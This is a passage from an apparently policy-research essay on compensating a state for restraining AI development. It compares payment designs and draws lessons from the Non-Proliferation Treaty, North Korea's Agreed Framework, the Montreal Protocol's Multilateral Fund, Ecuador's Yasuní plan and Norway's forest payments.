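A fixed yearly sum is easy to write into an agreement and to check, but both sides have to guess AI's effect on growth in advance. If they set the sum for growth of 3.5 percent and growth turned out to be 20 percent, the equal with a 30 percent chance would receive less than 1 percent of the payer's output in year ten, instead of the 24 percent it needed. If they set it for 20 percent and growth turned out to be 3.5 percent, the payer would owe more than its entire output.

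A payment set as a share of the payer's output adjusts as the economy grows, and governments already publish the output figures. But a constant share would be too high or too low in most years. At 20 percent growth, the same state would need 4.5 percent of the payer's output in the first year, nearly 17 percent in the fifth and 24 percent in the tenth.

Paying a share of the payer's output above an agreed path would avoid much of this. In the worked example, the state needs 149 of the 497 units that the payer produces beyond 2 percent growth, or 30 percent. That share is the same in every year and at every rate of AI growth. The two governments would have to agree on the path, the state's size and its chance of success, but they would not need to forecast AI growth. If AI added little growth, the payer would owe little or nothing. But it would also owe money on growth from other sources,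 such as immigration or an oil discovery, and would probably object.

The payer could instead share AI companies' profits. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could tax these profits and increase foreign aid, or that a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing a percentage of the profits of an index of AI-driven firms. Profits are easier to identify than AI's wider effects because they appear in company accounts, and a payer could more easily defend sharing a windfall than sharing its whole economy.

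But profits could be a poor measure of what the restraining state has lost. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain goes to customers, and the payer's economy could grow very quickly while its AI companies earned little. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that some leading developers were losing money around the start of 2025. Companies can also reduce their reported profits by spending more on research. Profits may also be too small to cover the payment. If AI profits came to 5 percent of the payer's output, a state that needed 24 percent of that output would require almost five times the total profits.

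### Can anyone measure AI-driven output?

A payer that wanted to share only the growth AI had caused would have to measure it. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that no line in the American national accounts identifies AI's economic impact. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles those accounts, is working on part of the problem. Its director, Arora (2026), announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics this year on the size of the American AI economy. They would cover AI production, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use.

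Existing categories make this difficult. The BEA's detailed tables list three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but only one general category for engineering services, according to an article published by SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum. Statisticians would have to use outside data to separate AI from the rest of each broad category, such as software publishing.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025. That is less than 1 percent of the economy, so a state promised a share of AI output would receive far less than one promised the same share of total output.

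A contract would also have to specify how to measure the sector's growth. *Measuring the AI economy* estimates that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for better and cheaper models, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. A base of $100 would become about $240 after one year by the first measure and $2,100 by the second. Spending is the more practical measure because the quality adjustment doesn't represent money the payer could transfer.

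The effect of AI investment on total growth is no easier to establish. The Spokesman-Review describes calculations that attribute 92 percent, 39 percent or none of America's growth in 2025 to spending on AI. The disagreement is largely over imports. Computer equipment accounts for roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia, so economists who subtract imports find a much smaller contribution. A payer would have good reason to prefer the lowest figure, since it would justify a smaller payment.

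The largest benefit may eventually come from people using AI at work, which is even harder to isolate. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If a payment depended on how much of that improvement came from AI, the two governments could argue about it every year. Tying the payment to an agreed path for total output would avoid that argument, but it would also mean sharing some growth that AI did not produce.

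### What money may not replace

In the worked example, the two states begin as equals, but with the 24 percent payment the restraining state has 271 units to spend in year ten and the payer has 470. The restraining state has received as much as it could have expected from going alone, yet the payer can now afford a much larger army. The gap in production is wider still, at 122 units against 619. This matters in a long war, because a country needs to make weapons itself or buy them from friends, and payments from its opponent would presumably stop.

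A government may also care about leading for its own sake. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes policies meant to establish "American AI dominance." Dennis and colleagues note that Chinese leaders, like American ones, have called global leadership in AI a national priority. A yearly payment, however large, would not give China that leadership.

Smaller countries may find the trade easier to accept. Forethought suggests that people in middle powers could become very rich in absolute terms even as their countries lost economic influence relative to the United States. Many small states already live comfortably beside much stronger ones. But countries that accepted the trade would still depend on a foreign government for a technology that their hospitals, banks and armed forces might need. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes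 aligning with one superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises middle powers to put the terms in writing and keep the option to leave.

Money would also give the recipient no say in what the payer builds, even though a disaster could harm both countries. The power sharing that Justen discusses would give the recipient that say. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the United States could also promise to defend other states in a war, in extreme cases with its nuclear weapons.

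Such guarantees could reduce how much cash a middle power wanted, especially if it had no powerful ally. Japan and South Korea would gain less because they already have American protection. The main threat to China is the United States itself, so an American promise to defend it against others would be worth little. Justen also suggests that the United States could make a verifiable promise not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities. China might value that promise highly, but checking it would probably require inspecting some of the most secret systems in the United States.

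## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty show that such a bargain can work?

The NPT, with 191 parties, is the largest agreement in which states have given up a dangerous technology in return for a promise of help with its peaceful uses. American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons, but only five more have built them since the signing, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The treaty offered too little help to account for the restraint that followed, and many of the states that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. Many people still give the bargain part of the credit, and AI proposals such as Belfield's copy parts of it.

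### Sharing began before the treaty

After the Second World War the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. Congress outlawed sharing it in 1946, even with Britain, and officials bought up uranium and thorium around the world. According to the Arms Control Association, President Eisenhower gave up this policy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. American officials feared that Moscow would score a propaganda victory in the developing world if the United States had nothing to offer.

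Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give uranium and other material to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity generation. The United States then trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA.

Countries that accepted American help promised to use it peacefully, but they did not have to promise never to build a bomb by other means. By the time governments negotiated the NPT, much of the help it would offer was already available.

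### How peaceful uses entered the text

The treaty began as a ban. Its supporters in the late 1950s mainly feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would set off wars between the superpowers or smaller states, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021). China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the United States more anxious to reach an agreement. The American and Soviet drafts of 1965 would have barred nuclear states from passing on their weapons and other states from acquiring any, but neither draft offered civilian technology in return.

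Non-nuclear states objected for different reasons. West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries and feared that the ban and its inspections would hold those industries back while their competitors in nuclear-armed countries escaped both. India complained that the treaty would restrict only the states without weapons. Poorer countries wanted a firm commitment to help them.

The United States and the Soviet Union made some concessions. Their identical drafts of August 1967 included an article recognising every party's right to civilian nuclear energy. Mexico then proposed that states with the technology should have a duty to help others develop it, and the draft of January 1968 included a weaker version of this duty and an article on disarmament. Later changes added equipment and materials to what states should exchange, and mentioned the needs of developing countries. Governments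 also proposed specific duties to hand over information and materials, but New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that the negotiators rejected them. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

### What Article IV requires

Under the first paragraph of Article IV, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it respects the ban on weapons. In the second, parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in member states without nuclear weapons.

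The treaty does not entitle a country to a particular reactor, a quantity of fuel or a sum of money. Suppliers may charge commercial prices. Members get no share of income from nuclear power or anything else, and no body is set up to decide whether a supplier has done enough. A dissatisfied state can complain at the review conference that the parties hold every five years. It can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

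Article V was more specific. At the time, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The nuclear powers agreed to make these explosions available to other parties as cheaply as possible, without charging for research and development. The idea turned out to be impractical, so the benefit became worthless without anyone breaking the promise. A promise of access to a particular AI model could lose its value in the same way, and probably much sooner.

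### Was it a bargain at all?

In the usual account, non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews histories that challenge this account. One of the historians it discusses, Dane Swango, argues that Article IV required the United States to give up very little. The United States was already helping other countries with civilian technology, and after signing it still chose whom to help according to its wider interests.

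Swango also doubts that the promise gave states much reason to join. Help with nuclear technology appealed most to countries that had none, but US officials worried about countries already advanced enough to build a bomb. And the treaty did not stop suppliers from offering similar help to states that stayed out, so a state could get that help without joining.

Brazil, for example, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell it nuclear plants and facilities for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Both processes can produce material for weapons. The German government maintained that the treaty allowed the sale. American pressure slowed the deal, and the two countries never carried out most of it.

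Suppliers later attached stricter conditions outside the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. This was much closer to a conditional transfer, since a state could lose its supplies by refusing inspection. But in 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, so India could buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons.

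*Into the bargain*, a history of nuclear diplomacy from 1958 to 1970, gives the non-nuclear states a larger role. The treaty required the superpowers to cooperate, but it also needed broad international consent to be legitimate. That need, and parallel talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, allowed the non-nuclear states to write some of their preferences into the text.

Both accounts could be right, because a promise can make a treaty easier to sign without changing what the signatories do. Jane Vaynman, a reviewer in Gavin and colleagues' collection, reads Swango as making a similar argument, that the promise helped make the treaty viable although few expected the nuclear powers to keep it. Swango's point about conditions matters more for a deal on AI, because a paying state would want its money to change the recipient's decision.

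Some governments doubted the nuclear powers' promises from the start. In 1975, when China was still outside the treaty, its vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian counterpart that Washington saw treaties as pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time. He attributed this view to Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state.

### Did civilian help lead to weapons?

A reward defeats its purpose if it helps the recipient do what it promised not to do. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying power reactors raised the risk. India, for example, took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that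 Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, also from 2009, studies help that leads more directly to a weapon, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. Kroenig found that states that received this sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he did not find the same effect for ordinary civilian help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues challenged Fuhrmann's conclusions in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

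Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. Much of the programme covers subjects that have little to do with weapons, such as cancer treatment and crop science. They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to have weapons programmes. This result is awkward for supporters of the bargain because the IAEA is supposed to both provide help and prevent proliferation.

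None of these studies can fully separate the effect of help from the reasons states sought it, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so one or two unusual cases can also change the results considerably.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, however, finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. An energy programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011), whose main case is Yugoslavia, argues that civilian cooperation can hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, partly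 by making it easier for scientists to leave.

In *Supply to Deny* (2020), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the United States used civilian nuclear assistance to bring states into the treaty, and that those receiving it tended to join sooner. Her later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, puts more weight on American influence in general. States with close ties to the United States needed little persuasion, while others wanted more before they would join.

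Egypt, for example, signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in February 1981, when it wanted American nuclear power technology. The United States signed a cooperation agreement with Egypt that June. Egypt shelved its reactor plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and construction of its first nuclear power station began only in 2022, with Russia as the supplier. The prospect of help apparently moved Egypt to ratify, but Egypt has stayed in the treaty for decades without receiving much of what it hoped for.

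### Paying states to give up fuel-making

The treaty allows uranium enrichment if inspectors can monitor it. A country can therefore build a plant openly, learn to run it, and shorten the time it would need to make a bomb. The United States has tried to close this gap by persuading countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing. As the Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts, President George W. Bush asked suppliers in 2004 to stop selling the technology to states that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration tried instead to write such limits into some of its agreements with individual countries.

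In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel, in return for access to American nuclear technology. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, calls this a "Gold Standard" agreement. The country now has four working reactors, which a South Korean company built with some American components. The agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

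The United Arab Emirates is probably the clearest case of a state accepting extra restraint in return for civilian nuclear technology. But it had no enrichment programme to close and could buy fuel abroad, so it gave up little by agreeing not to enrich uranium. It also paid for its own reactors. Saudi Arabia, which has said that it wants to enrich uranium, resisted the same terms for years.

### The reactors North Korea never received

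North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. By 1993 inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. The Agreed Framework it signed with the United States in October 1994 was much closer to a payment for restraint than Article IV was, because it tied specific benefits to specific steps.

North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until the first reactor was working. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation to build the reactors, which were estimated to cost more than $4 billion. South Korea agreed to pay most of this.

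| Promise | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant | At once | The freeze held until December 2002 |
| The United States arranges 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Until the first new reactor is finished | Deliveries often came late, and stopped after November 2002 |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors | Target of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the project ended in 2006 |
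| Both sides reduce barriers to trade | Within three months | The United States took small steps in 1995 and larger ones in 2000 |
| Both sides move towards normal diplomatic relations | No deadline | They never established relations |
| North Korea accepts full inspections, then dismantles its old reactors | As the new reactors near completion | The project never got that far |

In the American account, North Korea was to blame because it took the oil while working on another way to make a bomb. In October 2002 US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to staying in the NPT and to an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

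North Korea denied making the admission. It accused the United States of breaking the deal first, by falling years behind on the reactors and failing to normalise relations. President Bush had also called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and a Pentagon review had discussed using nuclear weapons against it. North Korea considered this a breach of the American promise not to threaten it with nuclear weapons.

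The enrichment work was a serious violation, but the United States was also slow to provide what it had promised, partly because Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing. A government that wants to pay another state for many years needs money from legislatures it does not control and support from successors who may oppose the deal.

North Korea had kept its main protection, the ability to resume making plutonium. The agreement left its small reactor intact and about 8,000 spent fuel rods in the country until the new reactors were well advanced. After the oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor within months and extracted plutonium from the rods. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. Its credible threat to resume the program did not get the new reactors built.

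The payments did restrain North Korea's plutonium program. Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years, and the country never finished two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States was already far richer and more powerful than North Korea when it signed, and the deal did not fail because that gap suddenly grew. A promise to pay can therefore break down even without the rapid change in power that AI might bring.

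### Other reasons not to build a bomb

Many countries never wanted nuclear weapons, or could not have afforded them. Paying them to abstain would have rewarded them for what they were going to do anyway. The treaty's long list of members is therefore weak evidence that its rewards persuaded countries to abstain.

Some countries with the money and industry to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, relied instead on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. As Gavin points out in his introduction to the collection, a state that protects its allies this way needs more nuclear weapons, but Article VI of the treaty obliges it to pursue disarmament.

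The United States also used threats. South Korea began work towards a bomb in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the project would endanger civilian nuclear cooperation and the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Nuclear help influenced this decision mainly because South Korea could lose it, along with American protection.

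Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why the effect of such threats is easy to miss. A government that depends heavily on the United States, and expects sanctions if it seeks a bomb, may never start a programme. Sanctions then fall mostly on the governments least likely to give in, so they appear to fail more often than they do. This suggests that threatening to cut off existing trade and support can work better than offering something new.

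Rivals have also restrained each other directly. Argentina and Brazil spent years outside the NPT, each suspicious of the other's nuclear work, but neither built a bomb. Agreements on cooperation and mutual inspection gradually gave each country confidence that the other was holding back, which no supplier of reactors could have provided.

These reasons often applied together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Japan, for example, had American protection, foreign trade to lose, a public that strongly opposed nuclear weapons and a large civilian nuclear industry that depended on imported uranium. Roland Popp, who introduced the histories that Gavin and colleagues review, judges that the treaty's promises of technology and disarmament were inadequate inducements. The evidence supports a modest role for civilian help. This help made joining the treaty easier, and once countries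 depended on it, the threat of losing it gave them another reason to comply.

### The treaty after the 2026 conference

In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the last draft forward because he saw no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as a line barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

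Iran is a party to the treaty, and the facilities were under IAEA safeguards. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and American officials accused it of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. A government that trusts inspectors may conclude that Iran should have cooperated fully, while a more suspicious one may conclude that accepting inspections offers little protection from attack.

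Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the dropped text, including limits on producing weapons material and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

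The non-nuclear states gave up a source of pressure in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They could have chosen another fixed period and asked for more disarmament before each renewal, but they extended it indefinitely. Russia and the United States have since cut their arsenals far below their Cold War peaks, mostly through deals with each other, and the other members have had little power to make them go further. A state negotiating over AI would have good reason to prefer an agreement that needs regular renewal.

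The treaty remains in force, and its members still say they support it. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain if they did not keep their own. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that divisions remained over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

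### How far does AI resemble nuclear technology?

A country can give up nuclear weapons and still use nuclear power. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. Suppliers can therefore sell reactors and fuel without selling enrichment plants. The separation between civilian and military technology is imperfect, as India showed, but it is good enough for suppliers to offer a useful civilian reward without handing over a weapon.

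AI has no dividing line this clear. The chips that run a hospital's software can also help train a frontier model, and a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults can also help attackers find them. MIRI's draft treaty therefore limits the size of training runs instead of sorting them by purpose. A state that accepted the limit could lose a kind of income that the NPT never had to replace.

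Access to models that stay on the provider's computers is the closest AI equivalent to reactor fuel, because the recipient gets the benefit without the means of production. But a country can stockpile enough fuel for several years and look for another supplier if one cuts it off, whereas it cannot stockpile a hosted model. Stafford and Trager, who model races for dangerous technology, read the NPT as a case where sharing knowledge helps keep followers out of the race. Sharing AI cannot work in the same way if followers only get access to hosted models.

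The speed of change may matter even more. An atomic bomb from 1945 would still be a devastating weapon today, even if other countries have better ones. North Korea tested its first bomb 61 years after the United States did, and other governments had to take it seriously at once. Non-nuclear states can therefore wait for decades without losing much of their ability to change their minds.

A state that stopped developing AI might lose its leverage within a few years, depending on what makes AI threatening. If a model of a fixed ability is enough to do great harm, for instance by helping to design a biological weapon, a latecomer's threat could last, and it would become cheaper to carry out as computing costs fell. If military or economic power comes from having better AI than a rival, an old model would offer little leverage. China's position in a deal with the United States would probably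 be closer to the second case, because China would be giving up a contest for the lead.

The NPT also never kept a close rival out of the nuclear race. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together, and both kept their weapons. Nobody offered the Soviet Union civilian reactors to give up its arsenal, and it is hard to imagine it accepting. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both joined the treaty only in 1992, as recognised nuclear powers. In Justen's example, the state that stops is China, the country closest to the leader in AI.

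The comparison works better for middle powers. If the United States and China agreed on limits for themselves and then asked others to stay below the frontier, they would be in roughly the position the superpowers held in 1968. They would probably have fewer countries to persuade and could offer each a more generous deal, though each country could also ask for more.

Cheating would be harder to detect in AI than in nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need physical material, which the IAEA can weigh, seal and check against a country's records. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Even so, inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity, but it is hard to tell from outside whether one is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Unlike plutonium, a finished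 model can also be copied onto a few storage drives. As training methods improve, smaller and less visible facilities could produce models that once needed a very large one.

A state that held back on AI would also need to check that it was getting its share of the benefits. IAEA inspectors check whether non-nuclear states keep their promise, but no inspector measures whether the nuclear powers have shared enough technology under Article IV. This gap has caused decades of argument but little immediate danger. A state that gave up its AI programme for a share of another country's gains would need to know what those gains were and have some way to respond if its share did not arrive.

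## Have states kept their promises to pay others for restraint?

Outside the nuclear field, governments have offered one another money to give up harmful refrigerants, leave oil in the ground and keep forests standing. The most successful fund has received more than $5 billion since 1991, while the least successful collected less than 1 percent of its target. Payers have been most reliable when the amount owed was small, experts could calculate it, and the payers themselves would suffer if the restraint ended.

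### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had made most of them, but use in China and India was growing and could eventually have cancelled out cuts elsewhere. Both countries stayed out of the protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

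The treaty requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. An incremental cost is the amount that following the rules adds to a business's spending. An executive committee, with seven members each from developing and developed countries, decides which costs count.

In December 2024 the committee agreed most of its cost rules for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced earlier refrigerants and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to cut them too. Under the rules, a manufacturer can claim for new equipment, technical help, patents and, for a period, higher running costs (Multilateral Fund, 2025). For home refrigerators, the ceiling is $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs eliminated, of which normally no more than $5.75 can be for running costs. A refrigerator factory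 that eliminated its use of 100 tonnes a year could therefore receive at most about $1.38 million.

Companies that produce the chemicals can claim lost profits and compensation for their workers when they close a plant. Lost profit is closest to what a state would want for giving up frontier AI, but it is easier to estimate for a chemical plant, which has past accounts and a product with a market price. The committee refuses to pay for factories built after a cut-off date (2020 for some countries, 2024 for others), because otherwise a company could build a plant just to collect money for closing it.

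Developed countries split the cost using the United Nations scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN budget mainly by national income. Every three years an expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need, and the treaty's members then negotiate a total. Budgets have grown from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. Countries receive the money in instalments and must report how they used each one before receiving the next.

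By May 2025 the Fund's income had reached $5.06 billion, including interest, and the committee had approved $4.28 billion of spending. The projects had eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does. This was 2 percent more than the Fund had expected.

The payers had strong reasons of their own to keep paying. CFCs released in Asia also thin the ozone layer over Europe and America, and Western chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The cost was also low. The Fund's income has averaged about $150 million a year, spread over more than 40 countries. Under fast AI growth, full compensation for a country one-twentieth the size of the United States would cost $280 billion in a single year. The Fund's total income over 34 years is less than 2 percent of that.

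Besides offering money, the treaty encourages countries to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with those that stay outside it. Members can also lose trading rights. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of refrigerants, the first time they had done this to any member, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

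The treaty also gives recipients some protection if the money falls short. It states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised finance and technology. If a country cannot comply because these are inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. An AI agreement could include a similar clause.

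### The Fund's smaller budget for 2027–2029

Members have recently agreed to give even this fund less new money. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, its record budget for 2024–2026 included $428.7 million left over from earlier years and called for $525.6 million in new contributions ($175.2 million a year). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money, almost a third less than in the previous budget.

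The expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the negotiations. The agreed budget covers at most 57 percent of that. At a preparatory meeting in July, China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted contributions to match the panel's estimate. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States called for more realistic figures, based on how much of the chemicals countries actually used rather than the maximum they were allowed. The panel had also assumed that 19 countries still outside the Kigali agreement would join, which it admitted was optimistic.

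The payers had a reasonable case, since the Fund was carrying over $335 million in unspent money. They had promised to meet agreed costs rather than pay a fixed sum, so it would be unfair to call the new budget a broken promise. But the dispute shows that payers have a lot of influence over what counts as a cost, even where recipients hold half the seats on the committee. Some delegations went further in 2023 and questioned whether contributions were binding at all, according to the trade publication Refindustry.

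Scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. These measurements have shown a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially powerful greenhouse gas. The members discussed the gap again in November but did not settle its cause. An AI agreement would have no equivalent measurement for checking whether its members had kept their word.

### Ecuador's oil

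In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. In return, he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from drilling. The plan became known as the Yasuní-ITT initiative, after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields. The United Nations Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in 2010.

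Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013, when only $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of the target, had arrived. Donors had promised about $116 million more for related work, but even with that the total was a small fraction of the target.

Ecuador had set the price itself, and no other country was obliged to pay any of it. Leaving the oil in the ground would have kept roughly 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, but every country would have benefited whether or not it contributed. Germany looked like the most promising donor after its parliament backed the idea in 2008, but its next development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute, partly because other countries with oil might then ask for similar payments.

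Donors also had to trust Ecuador, because a later government could take the money and drill anyway. Ecuador offered them certificates that promised a refund if this happened. But the refund would have come from a government that needed oil revenue and had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008.

Ecuador lost little by waiting for the money, because the oil was still there when the plan collapsed, and the state oil company began pumping it in 2016.

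In 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in these fields, although nobody abroad was offering to replace the income. The earlier appeal to foreign governments had failed to prevent drilling, and companies had already extracted some of the oil by the time of the vote. The government began closing wells in 2024 and expected the work to take several more years.

### Norway's payments for forests

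Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion in 2008 for reducing deforestation, and offered Indonesia the same in 2010. In both cases most of the money depended on results.

Brazil's national development bank managed the money through the Amazon Fund. Each year the fund compared deforestation with the average for an earlier ten-year period. It converted the difference into carbon dioxide, at about 367 tonnes per hectare, and valued each tonne at $5. If deforestation was 1,000 square kilometres below the average, the fund could accept about $180 million in donations. The formula set only a maximum, and Norway decided how much to give within it.

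Norway kept its promise. It had paid the full $1 billion by the end of 2015, and it continued to contribute. In 2019, while deforestation was rising, President Jair Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that oversaw the fund. Brazil no longer met the terms, and Norway suspended its payments. Losing the money did not persuade Bolsonaro to change course, and deforestation kept rising until 2021. Payments resumed after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored the fund in 2023.

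Indonesia had a worse experience. It stopped issuing new licences to clear primary forest and peatland in 2011, and later made the ban permanent. In 2019 Norway and Indonesia agreed that Indonesia had cut its emissions enough in 2016–2017 to earn a first payment, which they later put at about $56 million. The money had still not arrived by September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement and complained that Norway had not met its obligation to pay. Norway replied that the two sides were still negotiating the legal terms of the transfer. By then, eleven years after its original promise, Norway had funded preparatory work but paid nothing for lower emissions.

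The two countries signed a new agreement in September 2022, and Norway paid the $56 million soon afterwards. It has since made further payments, bringing its total payments for results to about $216 million. Norway probably never meant to cheat Indonesia, since it had the money and had already paid Brazil far more. The delay came from disagreements over procedure, which could hold up payments under any agreement.

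Paying for results protects the payer, but the recipient has to act first and then wait for the money. Indonesia waited about five years for its first payment and lost little bargaining power in that time, because it still had its forests.

### The $100 billion climate goal

At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. A note from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), *Sixth biennial high-level ministerial dialogue on climate finance* (2025), ties the goal to "meaningful mitigation" by the recipients, or real efforts to cut emissions. The promise was joint, so no government had its own share to pay.

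The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, counted a total of $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. By its count, the developed countries met their goal two years late.

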